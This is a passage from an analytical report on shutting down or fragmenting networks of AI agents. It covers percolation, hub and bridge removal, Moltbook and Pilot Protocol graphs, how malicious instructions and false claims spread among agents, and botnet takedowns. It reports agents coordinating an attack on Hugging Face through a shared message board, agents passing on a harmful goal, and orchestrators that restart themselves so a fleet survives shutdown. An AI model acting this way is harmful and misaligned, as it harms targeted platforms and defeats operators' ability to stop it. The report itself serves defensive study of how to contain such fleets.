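After 20% of accounts were removed at random, 78% of the original accounts were still connected, which is nearly all of the 80% left. Removing accounts by out-degree did far more damage. Removing the first 1%, about 400 accounts, cut off roughly 9,600 others.

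Moltbook wasn't unusually easy to break up, although Sodano and colleagues describe it as highly vulnerable to targeted attacks. Removing the 20% of accounts with the highest out-degree left about 6,000 connected, or 15% of the network. In the *NetBreaker* benchmark, removing a median of 20% of nodes by static degree was enough to reach a 10% target. The Moltbook experiment didn't test the usual form of hub removal, which ranks accounts by their links in both directions. That ranking, or one recalculated after each removal, might have done more damage.

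Removing the accounts with the highest out-degree probably worked so well because a few accounts comment on almost everything. Half of the accounts wrote at most one comment, while the most active wrote more than 120,000. If an agent never comments and only mass commenters respond to its posts, removing those commenters isolates it.

*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that, among 22,021 Moltbook agents, betweenness correlated more strongly with out-degree (0.875) than with in-degree (0.410). Ranking agents by out-degree therefore finds many of those that connect different parts of the network, without a map of its communities.

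But being connected in this graph is a weak sign of coordination, because even a comment that nobody answers creates a link. Only 33.5% of the accounts in Sodano and colleagues' network could reach one another by following links in the direction of the comments. The removal experiment ignored direction, so it probably overstates how many accounts could have worked together, both before and after the removals.

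### Communities on the same platform

Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, built a network of 17,417 agents and 161,320 directed links from the posts available five days after Moltbook's launch. To test whether its communities were just a by-product of the hubs, they repeatedly rewired the network at random while keeping every agent's in-degree and out-degree. The real network had much higher modularity than the rewired ones, and its communities were more equal in size. It also had strong hubs, with 10% of agents receiving nearly half of all incoming interactions.

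Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) found a modularity of 0.352, which they call relatively weak, in a smaller sample of 3,050 posts and 5,839 comments (*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*). Their reported mean degree of 4.164 and density of 0.011 imply about 380 agents, 1% as many as in the removal experiment. They didn't compare the result with randomly rewired networks, so it's unclear whether 0.352 is higher than chance would produce.

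Neither result shows how many links cross between communities. A network's modularity can be much higher than expected by chance even when most of its links are between communities.

### One platform, several networks

*Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) built several networks from the same 12 days of Moltbook activity and found very different communities depending on what counted as a link.

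| Two agents are linked if | Agents | Modularity | Links between communities | Largest community |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They posted in the same forum (strongest 10% of links only) | 9,999 | 0.653 | 35% | 73% of agents |
| They posted in the same forum, leaving out forums with over 100 members | 804 | 0.90 | Not reported | Not reported |
| One commented on the other's post | 14,067 | 0.299 | 70% | 13% of agents |

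The first and third modularity values come from a version of the formula that subtracts twice as much for chance as the standard one. The same communities would score higher under the standard formula, so these two values aren't comparable with 0.90 or with Ting and colleagues' 0.352.

Linking agents that share a forum creates a huge number of links. Before any filtering, the network had about 32 million links among 10,191 agents, or about 6,300 per agent, mostly because so many agents had posted in one forum, "general". The film actor network had the same problem. Two agents that posted in "general" may never have read each other's posts.

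The comment network is closer to what an operator needs, because each link records one agent responding to another, but the result depends on which comments the researchers collected. Price and colleagues had at most 100 comments per post and no replies to other comments, so their network is missing links around the most popular posts. They found that 1% of links ran in both directions, while Li and colleagues, who included replies, found 13%.

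The samples also differ greatly in size. Price and colleagues had 20,040 posts up to 8 February. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) uses 290,251 posts from the same period, even after excluding posts repeated more than 1,000 times. In that dataset, 81% of posts had comments. By contrast, Lu, Meng and colleagues analysed 2.36 million posts from January to March and found that 93.5% had no replies (*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies*, 2026).

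Combining several days of activity into one network can also connect agents that never ran at the same time. In Price and colleagues' data, the median account was visibly active for less than three minutes. After 4 February, a typical day's comment network had about 3,700 accounts, compared with 14,067 for the whole period. The daily networks in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* had no persistent hubs. A list of hubs based on last week's activity could therefore include many accounts that are no longer hubs.

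An account is not necessarily an independent agent. Lu and colleagues looked for four signs of coordinated accounts, such as duplicated content and synchronised posting, and 66.1% of the agents showed at least one. Of the accounts with profiles, 35.2% had verified identifiers from Twitter/X, which they take as a sign of a human operator. If one person runs 500 accounts and can be identified, shutting them down may take one request instead of 500 separate stops.

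The coordinated accounts don't explain the hubs, however. Lu and colleagues measured inequality in agents' links with the Gini index, which is 0 if all agents have the same number of links and close to 1 if a few agents have nearly all of them. It was 0.863 for the full Moltbook network and still 0.781 after they removed the flagged accounts. Moltbook is thus much more centralised than face-to-face contacts at a conference (0.371) but only somewhat more than emails at the company Enron (0.727).

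### Would removing bridge nodes work better on Moltbook?

No published experiment has removed agents from a measured agent network based on their community or their links to other communities. Sodano and colleagues used modularity to colour the communities in a figure, but not to choose which accounts to remove.

The closest work uses artificial networks. *Selective Control under Noisy Perception* (2026) generates networks with planted communities and treats the agents with the highest betweenness as bridges. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) found that a convention among simulated agents was easiest to overturn from the hubs, but their networks had no planted communities.

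Separating Moltbook's communities would probably take too many removals to be worthwhile, because so many links run between them. Hub removal worked better than separating communities once the share of links between communities passed 11% to 13% in the Poisson networks described earlier, or about 1.6% in Nguyen and colleagues' scale-free networks. In Price and colleagues' comment network, the share was 70%. An average agent there had about 15 links, so about 11 of them went to other communities. If those links were spread evenly, nearly every agent would be a bridge node.

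Even separating the communities completely might not be enough. The largest community in the comment network had 13% of the agents, which is too many for a 10% target unless that community also broke up. In the shared-forum network, the largest community had 73%.

The comment network may make bridge removal look worse than it is. Price and colleagues chose a setting that finds smaller communities, and fewer links would cross between larger ones. An operator also doesn't have to remove every bridge node. Starting with the agents that have the most links to other communities could work about as well as removing hubs, because many of those agents would also be hubs. The two methods worked about equally well on Musciotto and Miccichè's random scale-free networks.

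A few agents seem to carry much of the traffic between different parts of Moltbook. *MoltGraph* (2026) covers 11,874 agents over 30 days. The top 1%, about 119 agents, had 46% of the total betweenness but only about 10% to 12% of the total degree, so ranking agents by betweenness is worth testing.

It is unclear how different its targets would be from the hubs. The strong correlation between out-degree and betweenness in Li and colleagues' network suggests a large overlap. But in Price and colleagues' shared-forum network, only four agents were in the top ten for both degree and betweenness, and the agent with the highest betweenness wasn't one of them. A fair test would use the same comment network to compare removing agents by degree, by betweenness and by number of links to other communities, recalculating each ranking after every removal. Networks of 10,000 to 40,000 agents are large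 for adaptive betweenness but manageable for the faster methods.

### The Pilot Protocol's trust network

The Pilot Protocol is a communication network for AI agents. Its agents are private by default, and two agents can communicate only after agreeing to trust each other. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (Calin, 2026) analysed these trust relationships among 626 agents on 11 February 2026. Calin works for Vulture Labs, which develops and operates the protocol, and nobody else appears to have checked the analysis against the company's data.

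After Calin excluded agents' links to themselves, 1,567 links remained, an average of about 5 per agent. The largest component had 412 agents, or 65.8% of all agents. The next largest had 36, and 66 agents had no links to any other agent. The best-connected agent had 39 links by the registry's count, which includes agents' links to themselves.

Calin places the network near the percolation threshold because a third of the agents were outside the largest component, but the agents' degrees suggest that it is well above the threshold. The reported number of connected triples gives a κ (mean squared degree divided by mean degree) of about 9, and a giant component requires at least 2. A Poisson network with the same mean degree would have about 99% of its nodes in the largest component.

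The links are probably concentrated inside small groups, where they do little to connect the network as a whole. The average clustering coefficient was 0.373, so if one agent had two trusted partners, those two often trusted each other. Calin calculates that this is 47 times as high as in a random network of the same density. Many links also connected agents with neighbouring addresses. The registry assigns addresses in order of registration, so agents that registered at about the same time may form communities.

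Calin didn't look for communities in the links or test any removals. The "functional clusters" in the analysis, such as wellness and engineering, are groups of agents that describe their own abilities in similar ways, and their members may have no links to one another. A trust link is only permission to communicate, and the data don't show which links the agents used, so some hubs may rarely have sent a message.

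### Agents that choose their own contacts

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran their own network of 50 agents, so they could observe every contact. They gave the agents different personas and memories, set them no task, and let them communicate through a public feed, private messages and group workspaces. They ran the network ten times from the same starting point.

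Communities appeared in every run, with an average modularity of 0.43 and a standard deviation of only 0.03. But the result depends on the model and the available channels. Agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash or GLM-4.5-Air formed more connections than those in the main experiment, and limiting the original agents to the public feed produced larger tightly linked groups.

The networks also became much sparser without any intervention. Almost all the agents were in contact during the first hours, but after 65 hours the connected core was only a few pairs. In any hour, a pair that had recently started talking had a 57% chance of falling silent, and silent pairs rarely resumed. A community map from the first hour would have been a poor guide to the later network. These agents had no shared goal, and agents that need each other's work would probably stay in touch longer.

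### Channels as hubs

The graphs described so far show only agents, but agents often communicate through something that isn't an agent. In July 2026, OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models.)

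If every agent could read every message, and a link joined each pair of agents that used the board, the graph would have about 719,000 links. Every agent would have the same degree, and there would be no hubs or communities. Stopping any 20% of the agents would leave the other 80% connected, so removing hubs or bridges would work no better than stopping agents at random.

If the board is also a node, the same fleet becomes a star with 1,200 links, and removing the board leaves no two agents connected. Whether the graph includes the board then matters much more than the choice between targeting hubs and targeting communities.

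Some agents were more active than others, but none was as important as the main message board. METR estimates that one major coordinator sent about 10% of all task assignments while it was active. Stopping it would have left the senders of the other 90% running. The agents also used other, less important boards, so closing the main one might not have cut every connection.

Moltbook's forums play a similar role. Li and colleagues found that 70% of the English-language posts they analysed were in the "general" forum. When Price and colleagues left out every forum with more than 100 members, the shared-forum network shrank from 10,191 agents to 804, in 99 communities. They did this to make the smaller forums visible, but it has the same effect on the graph as closing the large ones. If the large forums were actually closed, agents could move to others, which the graph can't show.

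All of Moltbook's links also depend on a single website. Its owner could cut them all by shutting the site down, without identifying any hubs or communities. The agents would still run on their operators' computers and could contact one another elsewhere.

On the Pilot Protocol, the equivalent hub is the registry, which assigns addresses, stores trust relationships and relays the handshakes that create new ones. Shutting it down would stop new relationships from forming this way. Agents that already trusted each other might still be able to communicate, although some connections also rely on relay servers. If an operator shut down the best-connected agents but left the registry running, the surviving agents could still form new links. Calin names the best-connected agents as potential points of influence, but all 626 agents depended on the registry.

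A shared channel therefore deserves its own node in the graph, as does a shared model provider.

### Fleets with a designed coordinator

Moltbook's agents choose whom to answer, but in many fleets a developer decides who communicates with whom. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines two basic layouts. In a centralised system, the only links are between the orchestrator and each of the other agents. In a decentralised system, every pair of agents is linked.

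Neither a centralised nor a decentralised team is divided into communities. A centralised team is a star, so the orchestrator ranks first on both degree and betweenness. In a decentralised team, all agents tie on both measures, so neither measure helps decide which agents to remove first. Hubs and bridge nodes can differ only when several teams are connected.

Centralised teams are common, according to *PANDA* (2026), which describes a system for running fleets of agents. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) calls the orchestrator a critical single point of failure, but developers can remove that weakness. In *PANDA*, the orchestrator can save its progress with one or more other agents. If it fails, an agent with a saved copy detects the failure and restarts the task under a new orchestrator. To stop such a fleet, an operator would also have to stop the agents with saved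 copies or prevent them from replacing the orchestrator.

The layout in a design document may also not show the real coordinator. *Towards Traffic Modelling of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports measurements from a test system with three layouts, including a full mesh, where every agent sends messages to every other. In all three, an orchestrator dispatched the model calls for the agents' discussion. A graph of the messages in the full mesh would have no hub among the discussing agents, and stopping one of ten would leave the other nine connected, but stopping the orchestrator would end the discussion because no agent would receive its next call. All the agents also ran their models on the same server, a second hub missing from the message graph.

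A designed fleet can depend heavily on a single communication path. In *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), message faults caused sequential and hierarchical teams to fail in 96.5% to 97.2% of the runs where they would otherwise have succeeded. For flat teams, the figure was between 36.8% and 61.6%, depending on the model. In one example, the same undelivered message cut the only route for a piece of evidence in the sequential and hierarchical teams, while the flat team had a second, direct route.

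Those faults disrupted messages but left every agent running, so the experiment is closer to cutting links than to stopping agents. It suggests that cutting one well-chosen link can make a task fail even if most of the team remains connected. A percolation measure would not show this failure, because the largest connected component might hardly change.

*ResMAS* (2026), however, reports that a hierarchical team withstood disturbances better than a centralised one, and that resilience generally increased with the number of agents and links. The two studies don't conflict, because they compare hierarchies with different alternatives. But a label such as "hierarchical" isn't enough to predict how a fleet will respond to removals.

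No company appears to have published a measured graph of how its agents interact across its whole business, and the data may exist only in separate pieces. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system for monitoring IT operations in which an orchestrator and four other agents each write their own log, so someone has to join the logs to follow one request from agent to agent. A company with hundreds of such systems would have to do this for all of them before it could find the agents that connect its teams.

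## Does breaking up the network stop what the agents are doing?

Breaking up the network stops only activity that depends on links between agents. Harm that each agent can do alone continues. Something that spreads by contact usually stays in the piece of the network where it started. But some behaviour spreads to an agent only when several of its neighbours have already adopted it, and removing some of the hubs can make such behaviour spread further.

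### Agents that need no partner

Suppose every agent in the fleet of ten communities sends fraudulent emails at the same rate, without help from the others. Cutting the 2,500 links between communities prevents none of the emails. Stopping one agent per external link prevents about 17% of them, but so would stopping any other 17% of the agents, because the number of emails depends only on how many agents are still running.

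Fragmentation also does little to stop agents that already have what they need. Once a coordinator has handed out a list of targets, each worker can work through its share without further contact. Breaking up the network works best when the job requires agents to keep communicating with each other.

### Spread by a single contact

In the simplest epidemic models, one contact can be enough to pass on an infection. A malicious instruction spreads this way if a single message can persuade the agent that reads it. In a percolation model, the instruction crosses every link, but in practice some agents will ignore it.

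Let T be the probability that an affected agent passes the instruction along a given link. Early in an outbreak, each newly affected agent then affects an average of T(κ − 1) others, where κ is the same ratio of mean squared degree to mean degree as before. Salathé and Jones (2010), in *Dynamics and Control of Diseases in Networks with Community Structure*, cite this result for diseases. A large outbreak is possible only if the number is above 1, so the critical removal fraction for random removal becomes

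f_c = 1 − 1/[T(κ − 1)]

In the fleet of ten communities, κ − 1 is 4.5. If T is 0.5, each agent affects 2.25 others. Removing 56% of the agents at random is then enough to prevent a large outbreak, while destroying the giant component takes 78%. For hub removal, the figures are 23% and 42%. If T is 0.2, the instruction dies out without any intervention.

The table gives the results for T = 0.5, assuming the instruction starts in one community after the intervention and doesn't die out early by chance.

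| Intervention | Agents stopped | Agents the instruction reaches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | About 8,500 |
| Random removal | 5,560 | Only a few |
| Hub removal | 2,280 | Only a few |
| Bridge removal, one end of each link | 1,730 | About 550 |
| Community isolation | 0 | About 800 |

Bridge removal and isolation confine the instruction to one community but let it spread there. Hub removal shuts down more agents, but it prevents large outbreaks everywhere. The difference matters most if the operator acts late. If the instruction has already reached all ten communities, it could still spread to about 8,000 agents despite isolation, nearly as many as without any intervention.

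### Immunising bridges or hubs

Epidemiologists test these choices by immunising nodes instead of removing them. An immunised node neither catches the disease nor passes it on, so it blocks the spread just as a stopped agent would. An operator who can patch an agent to refuse the instruction that is spreading gets the same protection and keeps the agent working.

Salathé and Jones simulated networks of 2,000 people in 50 communities of 40. Each person had eight links inside their community, and another 2,000 links joined people in different communities, making up one-fifth of all links. To strengthen the communities, they rewired links between communities, one at a time, to join people in the same community. They then immunised the people who ranked highest on some measure and started an outbreak from one random person. Each case initially caused about three others.

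As modularity rose, the best-connected people were less often the ones who linked communities. When few people could be immunised, choosing them by betweenness led to fewer infections than choosing them by degree, and the advantage grew with modularity. Choosing them by random-walk centrality worked best. This measure counts how often a random path between two other nodes passes through a given node, so it includes longer routes as well as the shortest ones.

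Degrees varied little in these networks, so ranking people by degree identified few real hubs. Salathé and Jones therefore also used Facebook friendships at five American universities, keeping only pairs who shared a dormitory or studied the same subject in the same year. These networks had 620 to 13,081 people and modularities of 0.66 to 0.91. Random-walk centrality again beat degree, especially when few people were immunised.

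These rankings need a map of the whole network, which may not exist when a fleet has many owners. Salathé and Jones's alternative, the community bridge finder, follows a random path from node to node. If it reaches a node whose only link to the path is the one it just followed, it has probably entered a new community. It then checks two of that node's other neighbours for links back to the path and, if it finds none, immunises the node it came from. The bridge finder usually did at least as well as immunising random neighbours of random nodes, a method that tends to find hubs.

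Some bridge nodes have many more external links than others. *An Efficient Immunization Strategy for Community Networks* (Gong, Tang and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar search that favours those with many. On simulated networks and the same universities' Facebook data, it usually led to smaller epidemics than either the bridge finder or the random-neighbour method. It also left a smaller giant component in almost every case, and the two advantages followed a similar trend. This supports using the size of the giant component as a rough guide to spread by single contact.

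Their search did worse than the other two methods when modularity was between 0.95 and 0.97. Outbreaks in such networks rarely leave the community where they start, so immunising people in other communities is wasted effort. The other two methods did more to slow the disease inside the affected community. Salathé and Jones found the same reversal for their own bridge-finding method when communities were extremely strong.

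*Immunization of networks with non-overlapping community structure* (Ghalmane, El Hassouni and Cherifi, 2018) recommends giving more weight to bridges when communities are well defined, and to hubs in large communities when they are not. But *Community-based Immunization Strategies for Epidemic Control* (2014) reports that immunising people with mostly internal links helped in networks described as having strong communities, where about 30% of links ran between communities. In the Poisson networks described earlier, hub removal overtook bridge removal at only 11% to 13%, so "strong" may mean different things in these studies.

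### When almost every contact transmits

The best nodes to immunise also depend on how easily the disease spreads. Hébert-Dufresne, Allard and colleagues (2012), in *Global efficiency of local immunization on complex networks*, tested four ways of ranking nodes on 17 real networks: degree, betweenness, coreness (how deep a node lies in the network's dense core) and membership number. Communities can overlap, and a node's membership number is how many it belongs to. Nodes with high membership numbers connect many communities, so removing them first is similar to removing bridges.

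When the disease could barely sustain itself, ranking nodes by degree usually worked best. The disease then crosses only a few links and rarely reaches the same group twice, so removing as many links as possible works well. When the disease spread easily, ranking by membership was better in networks with dense communities. A hub whose neighbours are all linked to one another causes few new infections, because the disease would have reached those neighbours anyway.

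Immunising the nodes with the highest coreness had little effect. These nodes, in the dense core of the network, were the most likely to catch the disease, but it could spread around them. So the agents that a malicious instruction reaches first are not necessarily the best ones to stop.

Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues used two epidemic models, one in which recovered nodes are immune and one in which they can catch the disease again. On the power grid of the western United States, the best strategy with immunity was to separate the grid's modules by removing nodes with high betweenness. Without immunity, the disease kept circulating in each separate module, and ranking nodes by membership worked better because it weakened all the modules.

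An agent that rereads a corrupted shared file after each restart can be affected again, as in the second model. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) warns that shared memory makes it much harder to return a system to a clean state. Cutting the message links between communities would not help if agents on both sides could still read the same file.

Some instructions appear to spread very easily between agents. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a harmful goal passed among 30 agents through material they shared. Agents whose material had more readers usually adopted the goal earlier, mainly because the schedule gave them earlier turns. But being well connected hardly affected whether an agent eventually adopted it. Among agents with at least five turns, 93% of the well-connected ones and 92% of the others did. The experiment didn't test removing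 agents, but Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues found that hubs are the weaker target when spread is this easy and communities are dense.

### Harmful instructions and false claims

Even when an instruction spreads less easily, it may only have to reach one particular agent. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a research laboratory run by seven agents and gave one of them a harmful instruction. The instruction sometimes passed through several other agents before one used the laboratory's equipment to carry it out. Without defences, an agent carried it out in 23% of runs. The most effective defence was to give agents a false memory of resisting an unrelated malicious instruction and warning the others, which reduced the figure to 10%.

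The size of the largest component is a poor measure of this kind of risk. If only one agent could operate the equipment, stopping that agent would prevent the harm even if the other six stayed connected. A plan that breaks up the network well might still leave that agent running, in the same component as the agent that received the instruction.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, measured how a false claim spread among six agents in three layouts. One agent started with the claim, and each of the others had a private source of information to weigh against it.

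| Layout | Links per agent | Agents persuaded in the first step | Share of the other agents eventually persuaded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring | 2 | 0.67 | 20% |
| Intermediate | 4 | 1.33 | 33% |
| Complete | 5 | 1.67 | 33% |

In every layout, a third of the agents directly exposed to the claim believed it, so extra links increased the number of believers at the first step only by exposing more agents. The total then levelled off because only agents with a weak private source would believe the claim. In the ring, agents with better sources could keep the claim from reaching others who would have believed it, much as a removed node would. The agents followed the stated reliability of their sources in every decision, so the experiment doesn't show how readily they would believe false claims in ordinary use.

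Niu and colleagues also worked out when a claim multiplies. If each link carries a fixed amount of exposure τ and an exposed agent adopts the claim with probability q, the early multiplication factor is

R = qτρ

where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the network's matrix of links. This is the eigenvalue that Masuda found misleading about fragmentation because it stays high inside teams that are already cut off. Here that is useful information, since a claim that starts in such a team can still multiply.

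The result changes if each agent sends a fixed total amount, b, divided among its contacts. An agent that loses half its contacts then sends twice as much to each of the rest, so the factor is R = qb whatever the layout. In simulations of 32 agents with fixed exposure per link and q = 2/3, raising the number of links per agent from 16 to 30 increased the probability of an outbreak from 27% to 58%. With a fixed total per agent, the probability stayed between 16% and 28% across all the layouts tested.

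Cutting some of an agent's links may therefore do little if the agent redirects its messages to its remaining contacts. Cutting every link between two communities still keeps the claim from crossing, as long as nobody restores the links. Agents may then send more messages inside each community, however.

### Behaviour that needs several neighbours

An agent might join a risky plan only after several of its contacts have joined. The usual model of this is a threshold cascade, in which an agent adopts a behaviour once a fraction φ of its neighbours have adopted it. One neighbour is enough only if the agent has at most 1/φ links. Hubs have many links, so more of their neighbours must adopt the behaviour before they do, and hubs that don't adopt it can keep it from spreading.

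Removing a hub takes away this barrier and also makes its neighbours easier to tip. Suppose φ is 22%. An agent with five neighbours needs two of them to adopt the behaviour first, because one is only 20%. If one of the five is a hub and the operator stops it, the agent has four neighbours left, so one adopter is 25% of them and is enough to tip it.

*Compounding Vulnerability* (Cachero, 2026) measured the effect in simulated scale-free networks of 2,000 nodes with a mean degree of 4. The experiment removed the best-connected 10% of nodes and then started the behaviour at a single remaining node. When φ was 22%, the average cascade reached 0.86% of the network with the hubs in place and 23.1% without them. The behaviour spread to more than 10% of the network in none of the 1,000 trials with the hubs in place and in 377 of the 1,000 trials without them.

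The same removals made the network easier to break up. The share of links it would have to lose at random before falling apart dropped from about 83% to about 22%. An operator watching only connectivity would see progress while this kind of behaviour was becoming more dangerous.

Removing hubs enlarged cascades only in a narrow range of thresholds. When the threshold φ was 10%, most nodes were easy to tip, and removing hubs reduced the average cascade from 90% of the network to 43% by cutting the routes it used. Above about 25%, cascades stayed below 0.5% with or without hubs. Networks without large hubs showed no comparable increase. In five real networks, removing hubs raised the largest average cascade from less than 0.1% to between about 1% and 6%.

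Cachero also tested leaving the hubs in place but having them adopt the behaviour after a single neighbour did. The average cascade then reached 96.5%, compared with 18.7% when the hubs were removed in the same experiment. Hubs can therefore contain a behaviour or help it reach almost everyone, depending on how easily they adopt it.

The danger may be greatest if the operator removes some hubs and then stops. Albert and colleagues' scale-free network, which had the same mean degree, broke up after losing about 18% of its nodes, so removing 10% probably leaves a large connected component for the behaviour to spread through. In a smaller test by Cachero, removing 5% or 10% of nodes made cascades larger in all ten networks, but removing 20% did so in only four. In networks with more links, removing 20% still made cascades larger in every case, probably because those networks were still well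 connected.

Removing bridge nodes or cutting external links also leaves agents with fewer neighbours, which could make them easier to tip inside their own communities. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Communities can either help or contain a threshold cascade. Close neighbours reinforce one another's behaviour, but the behaviour has difficulty leaving a community with few external links (*Emergence of simple and complex contagion dynamics from weighted belief networks*, 2023). *Optimal network modularity for information diffusion* (2014) finds that when modularity is very high, the behaviour stays in the community where it began. *Optimal modularity in complex contagion* (Nematzadeh, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) extends the model to many communities and predicts that behaviour spreads most widely at intermediate modularity.

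Partly isolating the communities in a fleet could help a behaviour spread, although complete isolation would contain it. *Impact of Community Structure on Cascades* (2016) finds that communities have little effect on the final spread of a behaviour when only a few agents start it, but can have a large effect when a fixed share of the population does.

### Overturning a convention

Groups of agents also settle on conventions, such as a shared name for something. Passaro and colleagues tested how many determined agents it takes to overturn a convention. In their simulations, two linked agents each chose one of two words and scored if their words matched. Each agent remembered its last five interactions and chose words using probabilities taken from one of four language models.

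At the start, most of the 10,000 agents agreed on one word, while a committed minority always used the other. The table shows the smallest minority that overturned the convention in at least half of 200 runs, as a median over all models and word pairs.

| Position of the committed agents | Network with large hubs | Network with similar degrees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hubs | 3% | 6% |
| Random | 16% | 13% |
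| Low-degree nodes | 35% | 15% |

In every condition, the committed minority needed to overturn the convention was smallest, or tied for smallest, when the committed agents were at hubs. But the size needed varied widely around the medians. For hubs in the first network, the mean was 9%, because some conventions were much harder to overturn than others. In seven conditions with committed agents at low-degree nodes, the convention changed only when every agent was committed.

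Cachero found that hubs are hard to switch to a new convention but influential once they switch. If an attacker has placed agents in a fleet, the operator should check the hubs first, since one of those agents at a hub can have as much effect as about six at random positions. But shutting down a hub that still follows the safe convention could help the attacker.

The experiment doesn't show that removing hubs would undo a harmful convention. Passaro and colleagues placed committed agents at the hubs, where they kept promoting the alternative. A stopped agent can't promote an alternative, and the remaining agents still remember the old convention. An operator might do better to leave the hubs running with instructions to promote a safe alternative. Judging by the median for the first network, this would take about 300 of the 10,000 agents, although changing what agents do may be harder than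 changing which word they use.

None of these networks was built with communities, so the results can't show whether committed agents would be more effective at hubs or at bridge nodes, which connect communities. In a fleet with strong communities, hubs in one community might have little influence on the others.

A single agent can sometimes be enough. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, modelled how groups of agents form opinions. In their model, agent i's next opinion is

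bᵢ(t + 1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)[αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)]

Here sᵢ is agent i's initial opinion, γᵢ is how strongly it holds to that opinion, αᵢ is the weight on its current opinion, and wᵢⱼ is its trust in agent j. If one agent never changes its opinion and the others have no attachment to their initial opinions, every agent that trusts it, directly or through others, eventually agrees with it. The model closely matched the behaviour of language-model agents in star-shaped and fully connected groups.

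Breaking up the network confines such an agent to its own piece. Abedini and colleagues instead reduce the other agents' trust in a suspected attacker as the discussion proceeds. This weakens the attacker's links without stopping any agents or cutting useful links between the others.

### Teams that keep a bad habit

Separating teams can also cut them off from agents that would correct them. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026), ten agents played repeated games in which they could see some of the others' past actions. In three of the six games, an agent could gain by acting against the group's interest, for example by contributing less to a shared fund.

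Every layout had the same number of observation links. In those three games, the group did worst when it was split into two communities joined by a bridge, earning 13% to 33% less than with the best layout. Ilami and Heydari favour the explanation that each community settled into harmful behaviour and learned too little from the other to correct it.

That result is a reason for caution about isolated teams, but it doesn't test isolation, because this layout rearranged the links without reducing their number. When Ilami and Heydari varied the number of links, group earnings in the same three games tended to fall as agents could observe more of the others. In the shared-fund game, the group did best when agents couldn't observe one another. If agents are copying harmful behaviour, cutting links inside teams may therefore help more than separating the teams. All the agents ran on one small model,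 so other models may behave differently.

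## What have takedowns of botnets and criminal networks shown?

Networks often recover from takedowns because the survivors find new partners or recruit replacements. Percolation models leave this out by assuming that the graph doesn't react when nodes are removed. An operation can remove the right nodes in the right order and still fail if the network repairs itself faster than the operation removes nodes.

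### How a botnet receives orders

A botnet is a fleet of hijacked computers, or bots, whose owners usually don't know that criminals control them. In a centrally commanded botnet, every bot gets its orders from a server that the criminals run, so the graph is a star with the server as its hub. Seizing the server leaves the bots without orders, but they are still infected, and the criminals regain control if they can direct the bots to a new server.

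In a peer-to-peer botnet, the bots get instructions from one another, so seizing one machine leaves many other routes for those instructions. If such a botnet had the same links as the fleet of ten communities, a takedown would have to remove about 78% of the bots at random to fragment the network. Virus Bulletin's *Game over for GameOver Zeus botnet?* (2014) adds that the peer-to-peer design hides the botnet's infrastructure, which makes takedowns much harder.

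### GameOver Zeus and Emotet

GameOver Zeus was a peer-to-peer botnet that stole banking credentials. By 2014 it had infected between 500,000 and 1 million computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against "Gameover Zeus" Botnet and "Cryptolocker" Ransomware*. The FBI estimated the losses at more than $100 million.

The botnet also had some command servers. Ukrainian authorities seized and copied key ones on 7 May 2014, and police in several countries seized more from 30 May. Investigators didn't expect the seizures to be enough, because the criminals could quickly set up new servers elsewhere (Caldwell, in *Assistant Attorney General Leslie R. Caldwell Delivers Remarks for the Gameover Zeus*). They therefore also redirected the bots to a substitute server under a court order. The criminals fought back over the weekend, but by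 Monday they had lost control of more than 300,000 computers.

The department reported in *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption* that by July, all or nearly all the active bots were communicating only with the substitute server. The bots could no longer coordinate, but the number of infected computers had fallen by only 31%. In graph terms, the operation replaced the links between bots with a single link from each bot to the substitute server. Investigators controlled that server and could also use it to see which computers were still infected.

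Emotet, a botnet that installed other criminals' malware for a fee, relied on several hundred servers around the world. In January 2021, police in eight countries took control of these servers and redirected the infected machines to servers run by the police (Eurojust, *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action*, 2021). Eurojust called this approach new, although investigators had redirected machines in the GameOver Zeus botnet in 2014.

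Police then went further than they had with GameOver Zeus. According to Arete's *Good Europol Hunting* (2021), they planned to use the seized servers to send an update that would deactivate the malware on every machine that still contacted those servers. Such an update stops the nodes as well as cutting their links, but it can't reach machines that are switched off or prevent new infections.

### Aisuru and Kimwolf

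On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany acted against four botnets that flooded websites with traffic. Together, the botnets had infected more than 3 million devices, such as webcams and routers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). US authorities seized domains, virtual servers and other infrastructure, but did not clean the infected devices.

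*Who Invited Aisuru to the LAN Party?* (2026), by the security company Bitsight, gives a rare day-by-day record of the takedown and recovery of one of the botnets, Aisuru. Before the seizure, Bitsight recorded Aisuru sending its bots about 1,559 attack commands a day. On the day of the seizure, the count fell to zero, and Bitsight recorded no commands for about three weeks. Bitsight had also lost its connection to the servers, so the botnet may have resumed during that time. After Bitsight reconnected on 15 April, it counted an average of 521 commands a day, a third of the earlier rate.

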